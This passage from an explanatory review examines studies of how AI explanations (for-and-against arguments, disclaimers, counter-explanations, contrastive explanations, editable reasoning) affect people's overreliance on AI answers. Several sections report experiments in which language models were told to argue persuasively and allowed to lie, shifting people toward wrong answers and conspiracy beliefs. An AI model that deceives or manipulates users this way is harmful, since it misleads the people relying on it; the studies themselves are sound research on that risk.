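In a for-and-against explanation, the model writes supporting reasons and objections for every answer, including correct ones. Some readers may reject correct answers because of these objections.

### Getting a model to argue both sides

A language model can write the case for and against an answer from a prompt alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave a model an exam problem and an AI system's answer. They asked the model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The prompt included neither the correct answer nor the AI system's reasoning. The reader saw the problem, the answer and the two arguments, one after the other.

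One problem asked for the value of an integral, and the AI system correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. The argument in favour worked through the calculation. There was no real mistake to find, so the argument against listed ones that someone could make along the way. For instance, getting −1 instead of 1 at one step would lead to π²/4 + 2, another of the options.

Seeing both sides could help if the argument against an answer is more convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose a reader scores how convincing each argument is out of 10, and gives 8 to the argument for a right answer and 7 to the argument for a wrong one. With only those arguments, she will struggle to tell the answers apart. If she gives 3 to the argument against the right answer and 7 to the argument against the wrong one, the gap between the two sides is 5 points for the right answer and zero for the wrong one, so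 the answers are much easier to tell apart. But if she gives 5 to both arguments against, the gaps are 3 points and 2 points. The objections then make her warier of every answer without making her better at telling right from wrong.

To help people catch errors, a model's objections need to be stronger when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The objections about the integral would fit almost any calculus problem. A model that could find the actual error would write a much better objection, but it could probably also have corrected the answer.

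### An early test on factual claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims with different kinds of help. People who read a language model's explanation worked significantly faster than people who read search results, with similar accuracy. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

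Si and colleagues then showed people the model's explanations of both why each claim was true and why it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than those with search results. Combining search results with the model's explanations was no better than search results alone.

Some of the fall in overreliance may come from the format, because a text that argues both sides gives the reader a less clear verdict to follow. Suppose a model is right about 80% of claims. A reader who always follows it gets 80% right, while a reader who finds the two sides equally convincing and tosses a coin halves her overreliance but gets only 50% right. Si and colleagues' participants got more than 50% right.

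The comparison with search suggests a limit of the method. Both arguments come from the same model, so if the model has a fact wrong, the correct fact may be missing from both, but a retrieved passage can supply it. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers while explanations did not. Still, 80 people is a small sample for comparing at least four kinds of help, and the study could easily have missed a modest advantage of the method over search.

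### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues ran a larger test on problems that most people can't check for themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each person eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, so they had to base their judgement on what they read.

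Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, four of them correct, and judged whether each answer was right. Participants earned $0.25 for every correct judgement, plus a $3 fee.

The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answers, another saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups got one-sided explanations, and the other got explanations that gave the case for and against the answer. The table below shows Palod and colleagues' percentages, and its last two columns are calculated with the formulas for discrimination (d′) and general readiness to accept answers (c, where a lower number means greater readiness).

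| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

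People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also had the lowest rate of what Palod and colleagues call *false trust*:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The for-and-against group accepted 110 answers, of which 45 were wrong, so its rate of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 40.9%. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. The group saw 96 wrong answers and accepted 45 of them, so its rate of overreliance was 46.9%.

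Acceptance of wrong answers and false trust can move in opposite directions. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of right answers rose by more. False trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, was highest with the answer alone, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the answer alone.

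False trust also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If R1 had been wrong on 10% of the problems instead of half, the same acceptance rates would have given false trust of about 9% for the answer alone and 7% for the for-and-against explanation. False trust rates from different studies can't be compared unless the systems were equally accurate.

### Was the for-and-against explanation the only one that helped?

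In Palod and colleagues' study, all four kinds of explanation had a higher d′ than the answer alone, and the full trace had the highest, slightly ahead of the for-and-against explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the for-and-against explanation was the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

They also say it was the only format with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. But the same was true of the summary, with which acceptance rose from 60.4% to 66.0% for right answers and fell from 54.2% to 51.0% for wrong ones.

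The for-and-against explanation has nearly the highest d′ in the table, yet people who saw it were no readier to accept answers in general. They accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as the answer-only group, but accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. The groups shown the full trace or the one-sided explanation both accepted a larger share of answers than the answer-only group. If this pattern is real, the for-and-against format would suit settings where accepting a wrong answer does a lot of damage.

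But the pattern may be due to chance, because the study was small. The for-and-against group judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for the answer-only group. (The main text gives 53.8% for the answer-only group, which doesn't match the acceptance rates.) With 192 judgements in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if we treat each person's eight judgements as independent. Palod and colleagues' 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points. The difference in d′ is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.26, so it could also be due to chance.

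Palod and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for differences between people and between problems. In this analysis, people judged more accurately with the for-and-against explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017).

These p-values look too small for the amount of data. The regression compares the odds of a correct judgement in two groups, and the logarithm of that odds ratio has a standard error of at least

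√(4/192 + 4/192) ≈ 0.20

The standard error reaches that minimum only when people are right half the time. Yet the published interval for the first result, an odds ratio between 0.53 and 0.97, implies a standard error of about 0.15, which would have required about 75% more judgements than the study had. The second result has the same problem. A direct comparison gives a difference of 11.1 points in the acceptance of wrong answers, with a 95% interval from about −25 to +3. Both results are therefore promising but not established.

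For each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanation (83%), even though DeepSeek-V3 had written it without access to R1's reasoning. The figure was 72% for the for-and-against explanation and 57% for the full trace, the only one of the three that came from R1.

Helpfulness ratings were more closely related to acceptance for the full trace than for the for-and-against explanation. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. For the for-and-against explanation, the figures were 60% and 51%, so people could find the text helpful and still reject the answer. However, people gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

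The results also varied with how well people said they knew the problem. When participants said they might solve it given more time, they were right 64% of the time with both sides and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 57% and 47%, though they did slightly better with the full trace, at 59%. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right less often with both sides (62%) than with the answer alone (80%). The objections may have led some people to abandon something they knew, but the 62% seems to be based on only 13 judgements.

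### Would a short warning do as well?

A reader who sees an argument against an answer gets specific objections, but also a reminder that the answer could be wrong. Palod and colleagues had no group that received only the reminder, so we can't tell how much the objections themselves contributed.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a reminder of this kind and two other ways to reduce overreliance. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice always included supporting reasons, and the researchers made it wrong half the time on the logic questions.

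One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with an added instruction to verify the information because the model might not have their full context. A third saw it with highlighting on the words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because agreeing with advice that matches your own answer doesn't show reliance. The table gives their results for the logic questions and the d′ and c values calculated from those results.

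| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting can reduce overreliance without making people much better at telling right advice from wrong. People followed 18 points less of the wrong advice but also 14 points less of the right advice, though the latter drop was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that the three interventions can reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve *appropriate reliance*, which they measure as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

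The exception was the plain disclaimer, which raised that ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04). This improvement is surprising because the disclaimer was the same sentence under every answer, so it gave readers no information about which answers were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to check the logic, which they could do because the question contained everything they needed. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars, where there was much less to check.

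This result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared each of three interventions with ordinary advice, once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, where they used three definitions of reliance. That makes 12 comparisons of the ratio, and only this one had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such result in 12 is not unusual even if none of the interventions works.

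Still, a for-and-against explanation takes far longer to read than a disclaimer, so it should work better. A useful experiment would compare it with a one-sided explanation that ends in a warning. Bo and colleagues also found that extra effort didn't reliably help. People spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice, relative to their first attempt, when they had to work out the implied answer themselves, but the ratio did not significantly improve.

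### Showing objections only to people who trust the system too much

Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, and the same could happen with objections. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tried showing objections only when people's trust in the assistant was high.

In the experiments, members of the public answered 30 two-option science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, people answered alone, saw a recommendation from a simulated assistant, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that also overstated its confidence.

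Doctors' trust in the assistant considerably affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Whenever a person's trust rose above 8, the next recommendation came with a *counter-explanation*. GPT-4o, which was instructed not to reject the recommendation completely, had written one or two reasons why it might be wrong. A typical counter-explanation gave bronchitis as the likely diagnosis and then mentioned something else that could explain the symptoms, which makes it close to a short for-and-against explanation.

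At these moments of high trust, overreliance was 10 to 23% lower than in a group that never saw counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8 to 20% more accurate. The sum of the rates at which people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice was 19 to 36% lower. Since the sum generally fell by more than overreliance did, people don't seem to have rejected more right advice as a result.

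A third group saw counter-explanations with every recommendation. They benefited less, and with the overconfident assistant, they did worse when their trust was high than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine objections less closely when they always appear. If so, Palod and colleagues' results from eight problems may be better than those in daily use.

The comparison at moments of high trust has a weakness, though, because Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned people to groups but couldn't assign when each person's trust was high. Counter-explanations may affect trust, so the people who still trusted the assistant after seeing several of them may differ from those who trusted it in the other group. Across all disagreements with the assistant, at any level of trust, the improvements were smaller, and Srinivasan and Thomason did not test them for significance.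 The groups were also small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each.

Making people stop and think may account for part of the effect. In a separate experiment with the science questions, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds before deciding and saw no new text. This also reduced overreliance.

The method would be hard to use in a chatbot because the user's level of trust is unknown. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier questions, and none reliably detected high or low trust. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could adjust their trust when the assistant was wrong, whereas the cyclist might not discover for weeks that the folding bike was a bad choice.

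### Do manufactured objections put people off right answers?

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more right answers with a for-and-against explanation (67.7%) than with the answer alone (60.4%), but fewer than with a one-sided explanation (74.0%). Most chatbots already give reasons for their answers, so a developer who adds objections is moving from a one-sided explanation to a for-and-against one. If we take the percentages at face value, that change lowers acceptance of right answers by 6.3 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1.

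Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose people see 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers newly rejected | Wrong answers newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 56 |
| 36% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 57 | 11 |

Palod and colleagues set the error rate at 50%, where objections prevent more mistakes than they cause. At 10%, objections would lead people to reject about five more right answers for each additional wrong one they caught. That could be worthwhile for a diagnosis, where accepting a wrong answer may do far more than five times the harm of rejecting a right one, but probably not for a film recommendation. The estimated break-even error rate is 36%, but it could be much higher or lower because both effects are uncertain. Still, the more accurate a chatbot is, the more of its objections will be to right answers.

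A model may also be able to make a convincing case for the wrong side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against the theory. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory.

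Each participant heard only one side, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people can compare the two. The truth also had some advantages, since arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for it. But asking a model why a right answer might be wrong is also asking for a case against the truth, and these results suggest that readers can't count on that case being noticeably weaker than the case for it.

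Developers could avoid manufactured objections by showing only those the model produced without being asked. Srinivasan and Thomason did this in their last experiment, which replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model reasoned through each science question ten times, and the assistant recommended the most common answer. When a person's trust was high, the assistant also showed the reasoning from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one. Overreliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56% in a group without this feature.

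In the bike example, seven of ten runs might recommend the folding bike and three the hybrid. The user would then see an argument for the hybrid that the model had reached by itself, and she would know from seeing it that the runs had disagreed. If all ten runs agreed, she would see no objection, so fewer correct answers would come with one. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake in every run, because the user gets no warning. It also doesn't account for what she was considering herself, so an argument for the hybrid won't help her much if she was wondering about the bus.

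## Does it help to compare the AI's choice with the user's own?

To compare the folding bike with the option the cyclist has in mind (the foil), the assistant needs to know what that option is. It can ask her or predict it from what other people have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, and also tested whether people made better choices without the AI afterwards.

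### Predicting what the user would choose

Participants recommended exercise to fictional people, choosing from seven options including pilates, boxing and swimming. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and retired. She does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys group and indoor activities. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. The system builds its explanation in four steps.

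1. A *task model* chooses the fact. It scores each exercise on seven features: whether it is too hard, whether it is too easy, whether it serves each of three goals (cardiovascular health, muscle and flexibility), and whether it suits the person's preferences for setting and company. Each feature has a weight, and an exercise's score is the sum of its weighted features. Buçinca and colleagues estimated the weights from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.
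2. A *human model* chooses the foil. It has the same form, but its weights come from 100 choices by 20 online workers without expert training. The foil is the exercise it scores highest, leaving out the one the AI suggests.
3. A *contrast module* subtracts the foil's weighted features from the fact's, one feature at a time. A positive difference favours the fact, a negative one favours the foil, and features with no difference drop out.
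4. A language model, GPT-4, puts the remaining differences into prose and adds everyday knowledge, such as the fact that pilates lengthens muscles.

The weighted scores below are invented, but they would produce the explanation that participants saw for Natalie.

| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | 3 |
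| Indoors, in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With the expert's weights, pilates scores 5 and resistance training scores 3. Suppose untrained people give muscle twice the expert's weight and flexibility a third of the expert's weight. Pilates then scores −1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 4 and resistance training scores −1 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 5, so the human model gives resistance training as the foil.

According to the contrastive explanation for Natalie, resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation leaves out intensity and preferences. The one-sided explanation covers intensity, goals and preferences, although resistance training may suit Natalie just as well on some of them.

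Lipton left open how to treat differences that favour the foil, which here is the user's choice. Buçinca and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to acknowledge the foil's advantages in the opening sentence and to cover only the advantages of the AI's choice in the bullet points that follow. The reader therefore gets both sides, but most of the detail supports the AI's choice.

The human model picks the foil, but the subtraction uses only the expert's weights, so the human model has a smaller role than the paper's title suggests. The explanation can therefore show that pilates is better for flexibility, but not that people tend to give flexibility too little weight. Comparing the two sets of weights might reveal that misconception directly.

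The predicted foil is also a rough guess at what any one person would choose. The human model correctly predicted which of two exercises people preferred 69% of the time when tested on people whose choices it had not seen. For 60% of a new set of characters, its first choice was the same as the expert model's. When the two matched, the system used the human model's second choice as the foil but still presented it as an exercise "many people" would choose.

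### What people learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after removing those who seemed careless. Each participant chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, then for another five without help. The researchers measured learning by participants' performance on the last five, adjusted for their performance on the first five. They simulated the AI and set it to be right on ten of the 14 assisted questions (71.4%).

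One group had no AI help, and another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw the suggestion compared with another exercise before they chose. One group's comparison used the predicted foil, and the other's used an exercise picked at random. The last group chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion compared with their own choice and could change their answer.

| What participants saw | Later accuracy, alone | Wrong suggestions followed |
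|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with their own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who had seen the predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher afterwards than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02 after correcting for multiple comparisons), or about 0.4 of a question out of five. Accuracy during the assisted questions was not significantly lower with the predicted foil (56%) than with one-sided explanations (58%).

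Part of the gain could come from better information rather than from the comparison. GPT-4 received a list of the features on which the expert model preferred each exercise when it wrote the comparisons, but for the one-sided explanations it received only the suggested exercise and had to work out the reasons. However, the comparisons with a random exercise used the same kind of list, and people who saw them later scored only 2 points higher than the one-sided group.

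That result suggests that the choice of foil matters, as Lipton's account predicts, but the evidence is weak because the 6-point difference between predicted and random foils could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test may also have made random foils seem better than they would in other settings. Buçinca and colleagues point out that any of the seven exercises is likely to meet some of a character's needs, whereas a medical treatment picked at random would often be absurd.

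Participants who saw the AI's choice compared with their own first choice had a later accuracy of 43%, not significantly different from either the predicted-foil group or the one-sided group. Their own choice should have been the best foil, since the system didn't have to guess it. One possible reason it didn't help more is that these participants saw fewer comparisons. When their first choice matched the AI's suggestion, there was nothing to compare, so they got a one-sided explanation. People working alone were right about 30% of the time, so this probably happened on at least three of the 14 questions.

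They did learn something. Their first choice on each question, made before they saw any advice on it, moved closer to the expert's as the study went on, and even their wrong choices improved. The people without AI showed no overall improvement. The trend was weak (an absolute correlation of 0.15), but it is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the five final questions.

The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable than the others. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise for more than half of the study, but they don't describe doing this for the group without AI. If they didn't, only the AI groups lost some of their weakest members, which would exaggerate the gap between 47% and 32% but not the gap between 47% and 39%.

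People who scored high on a questionnaire about *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, also gained more. Their later accuracy was 52% with the predicted foil and 40% with one-sided explanations, compared with 42% and 38% for people who scored low. Enjoyment of hard thinking, which mattered for the reasoning graphs in *Graphionale*, made no significant difference here.

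These are short-term results on a simple task. The final questions came straight after the assisted ones, so we don't know what participants would have remembered a week later. They were learning general facts that apply to many characters, such as which exercises improve flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in tasks such as hiring, where there are fewer such facts to learn.

A chatbot would also have to do much more than GPT-4 did in this study. A separate model, built with an expert, had already chosen the exercise and identified the relevant differences, so GPT-4 only had to put them into words. Even so, one of the researchers read every explanation and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences. A chatbot that chooses the folding bike, guesses the foil and lists the differences by itself has no trusted scores to subtract from one another. Its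 comparison is a self-explanation and can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

### Why people still followed wrong suggestions

Participants followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions whether the explanation compared its choice with the one they were predicted to make or was one-sided. Based on their overall accuracy, we estimate that both groups also followed about three quarters of its right suggestions. So the comparison improved what people could do later, but not their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones at the time.

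The design of the wrong suggestions helps explain this. When the simulated AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that the human model predicted people were most likely to choose by mistake. The foil was the second most likely mistake, which Buçinca and colleagues describe as an even worse choice.

Suppose swimming is the best exercise for a character, but people tend to choose cycling or, less often, a mix of jogging and walking. The AI wrongly suggests cycling, and the explanation compares it with the mix of jogging and walking. Everything in the comparison may be true, and cycling may well be the better of the two, but the explanation leaves out swimming, so a careful reader would choose cycling.

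The comparison also seems to have narrowed people's attention to two of the seven exercises. When participants who saw it rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the displayed foil than people in the one-sided group were to choose that same exercise. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. The predicted foil was not the right answer to any of the 14 questions, so anyone who switched to it was wrong.

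The explanations of wrong suggestions were also unfaithful. The human model picked the exercise, but the stated advantages came from the expert's weights. The advantages were real but played no part in the choice.

The 58% probably overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. A better measure is how often people answered those four questions correctly. They did so 29% of the time without AI and only 14% with it, so the wrong suggestions roughly halved their accuracy.

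In ordinary use, the user's own idea will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong. For example, a doctor may be thinking of the standard treatment when the system wrongly recommends another. A good comparison might remind her why the standard treatment suits this patient. But a comparison might also briefly acknowledge the standard treatment and then list three advantages of the wrong one. The predicted-foil group never faced this situation, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger. A for-and-against explanation would at least include objections to the AI's choice.

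### Feeling in charge

After the task, participants rated how free they had felt to choose, how competent they felt, and how much they trusted and identified with the AI. Participants who saw a comparison before choosing felt freer than those who saw a one-sided explanation, and about as free as those who had no AI.

Random foils had the same effect on this feeling as predicted ones, so seeing two options seems to be enough. But people who felt freer as a result followed wrong suggestions about as often as everyone else. Of the aspects of agency described earlier, the predicted foil improved skill and felt control but did not change independent judgement during the task.

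People who saw the AI's choice compared with a prediction of their own learned more than people given one-sided explanations, but they felt no more competent. Across all the groups with AI, felt competence and learning were uncorrelated. Asking users whether they were getting better at the task would therefore have missed the main benefit of the comparison.

The group that chose first felt less free than people who saw a comparison before choosing, and no more competent than people with no AI. This was despite committing to 14 answers before seeing any advice on them, which seemed to give them more independence than the other AI groups had. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted this result, thinking that an AI that criticises each decision after the fact might come across as a micromanager.

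Participants who felt freer tended to follow wrong advice slightly less often (feeling free had a correlation of −0.15 with overreliance), but this does not show that the feeling protected them. One item in the questionnaire asked whether the AI had strongly influenced the participant's recommendations. People who had ignored its advice had good reason to say it had not, and that answer counted as feeling free.

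### When the comparison answers the wrong question

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied a different kind of system, software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Such an agent chooses its actions using a tree of goals and ways to achieve them, so it can derive an explanation from that tree. To answer "why X rather than F?", it leaves out every reason that applies equally to both.

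One example is an agent that uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that it wants kitchen coffee and that a colleague called Ann is not in her office. If the question is why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, the answer contains only two of those reasons, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use it.

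If the user doesn't state a foil, the agent finds every action it could have taken instead, rather than predicting which one the user has in mind, and keeps any reason that bears on at least one of them. The answer is longer than it would be with a single foil, but it is less likely to leave out the reason the user wanted.

Winikoff asked people to judge a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone in three situations each. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. After he removed unreliable responses, 104 remained. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. However, another passage of the paper swaps the robot's and drone's medians for full explanations.

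Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who were given none. Contrastive explanations may therefore have done well mainly because they were compared with full explanations that did badly.

The full explanations were long lists of mostly obvious reasons. For example, the robot's reasons for taking ingredients from the cupboard included that it had not collected them and that its goal was to make pancakes. Two of the drone's full explanations also cited a task to guide a rescuer, although its task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions left out this apparent mistake, which might explain some of the extra trust in the drone.

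When Winikoff showed everyone both the contrastive and the full explanations, people preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. A contrastive explanation can leave out what the reader wants to know. For example, a robot that flipped a pancake gave the contrastive explanation "I did this because I have a spatula." That is a good answer if the alternative was tossing the pancake in the air. But a reader who wondered why the robot flipped it now, rather than later, needed to know that the first side was ready, and only the full explanation included this.

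The drone's low battery may be a similar case. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew to a charging station instead. Its contrastive explanation was that it had not reached the station yet, which explains why it flew there rather than starting to charge. Most readers would probably have wondered why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and only the full explanation told them that its battery was low.

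Winikoff advises designers to make sure the foil matches the user's expectation, for example by having the user state it. Besch and Gerstenberg mention another danger, that an explainer who chooses the foil may favour one that is easy to argue against. For example, an assistant that has no good comparison between the folding bike and the bus could compare the bike with a unicycle instead.

Both systems in Winikoff's study acted correctly, so he could treat higher trust as an improvement. But we can't tell from the study whether contrastive explanations would also have made people trust a robot that flipped the pancake too early.

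### Does criticising the user's choice inform her or just persuade her?

If the safest way to find the foil is to ask the user for it, the assistant's reply will criticize something the user has just said. Earlier experiments found that people follow fewer wrong suggestions when they decide before seeing the AI's advice and a one-sided explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants who decided first followed 59% of the wrong suggestions, about the same as everyone else. The researchers suspect that a direct argument against the participant's choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

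A criticism that informs people should change more minds when it is right than when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had 123 students each answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the last discussion, the model always argued against the student's answer, which was right about half the time.

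Students switched to the model's answer 79% of the time: 76% when the model was arguing for the right answer and 82% when it was arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criticism raised their average confidence from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

This was close to a worst case. Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, whereas the explanations about exercise contained true statements. The researchers also chose the question each student was least confident about. They estimated from the students' confidence ratings that about 40% would have switched by chance.

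The arguments themselves seem to have mattered, because in a later experiment, having a conversation with people persuaded them substantially more often than just telling them which answer the assistant considered correct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people of right or wrong answers. It raised their accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. Criticism from a reliable assistant can therefore help people a good deal, even if they can't tell that the assistant is reliable.

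People may also fail to learn from experience whether an assistant is reliable. When Jones and colleagues revealed the right answer after every conversation, people followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, which the cyclist also lacks, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to discount the bad assistant.

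Criticism of a user's choice can both inform and persuade. People who chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better later did better on their own than people who had no AI, because the facts they read were true and useful for other characters. But they also followed wrong suggestions as often as anyone else. Buçinca and colleagues warn that a design that teaches well could also spread misinformation if the AI's explanations were false.

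Suppose the cyclist tells the assistant she was planning to buy a hybrid, and it replies that the hybrid is faster on the road but that the peak train carries only folding bikes. If the train does have this rule, she has learned something she can pass on to anyone who takes it. But the reply would sound just as sensible if the rule were false, and she may then give up a better bike for no reason. Jones and colleagues found that arguments for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer, so she would be best protected if she already knew the train's rules.

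## What do users gain from editing the reasoning or running what-if tests?

To correct a mistake in an assistant's answer, a user can edit the faulty step in the assistant's written reasoning and get a new answer, or she can run a what-if test by changing a fact in her own message and asking again. Designers hope these controls will also help people find mistakes they hadn't noticed.

### Changing one step and regenerating the rest

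Suppose the assistant shows the cyclist its reasoning as numbered steps:

1. The peak train carries only folding bikes, so the bike must fold.
2. She lives on the third floor without a lift, so the bike must be light.
3. Electric folding bikes are heavy and cost more than £900.
4. A light folding bike without a motor is the best choice.

In an *editable chain*, the user changes one step, the system keeps the steps before it, and the model regenerates the steps after it. The user then compares the new answer with the old one. If the cyclist changes step 2 to "The building has a locked bike shed on the ground floor, so weight doesn't matter", the system keeps step 1 and the model rewrites steps 3 and 4. The model might now recommend a heavier, cheaper folding bike.

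*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) lets users edit a model's reasoning using only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to number its steps and ask whether the user wants to edit, delete or replace any of them. After an edit, the model should update only the steps that depend on it and give no final answer until the user approves the chain. In the one worked example, a user asks how to make language models treat minority dialects fairly. The model's fourth step looks for causes of unequal performance, and the user adds that not all dialect variation comes from a lack of training data. The model then expands step 5, which had recommended collecting more data, to include correcting old data that people had mislabelled.

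Yoo did not test Co-CoT on people, so we don't know whether ordinary users would make such thoughtful edits. The method also relies on the model to follow the prompt. The model determines which steps depend on an edit, and nothing guarantees that it will base its final answer on the approved chain. Yoo also proposes recording users' edits so that the model learns to write steps they prefer. This could save people from repeating corrections, but someone who regularly deletes objections to her plans would start to see fewer objections.

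Users can also correct a step in a follow-up message, but the model may admit the mistake and then make a similar one, according to *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method lets users edit the response directly, keeps the correct steps, and condenses the edited reasoning into a new prompt. On science and mathematics problems, it improved the rate of successful corrections by more than 25% over other methods and used about 40% fewer tokens. These figures measure how well a model uses a correction once someone has found the step that needs it.

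### An editable tree of reasoning

That step is hard to find in a long reasoning trace. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called Hippo that turns a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics. If someone asks where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beaches and split into famous resorts and quieter ones.

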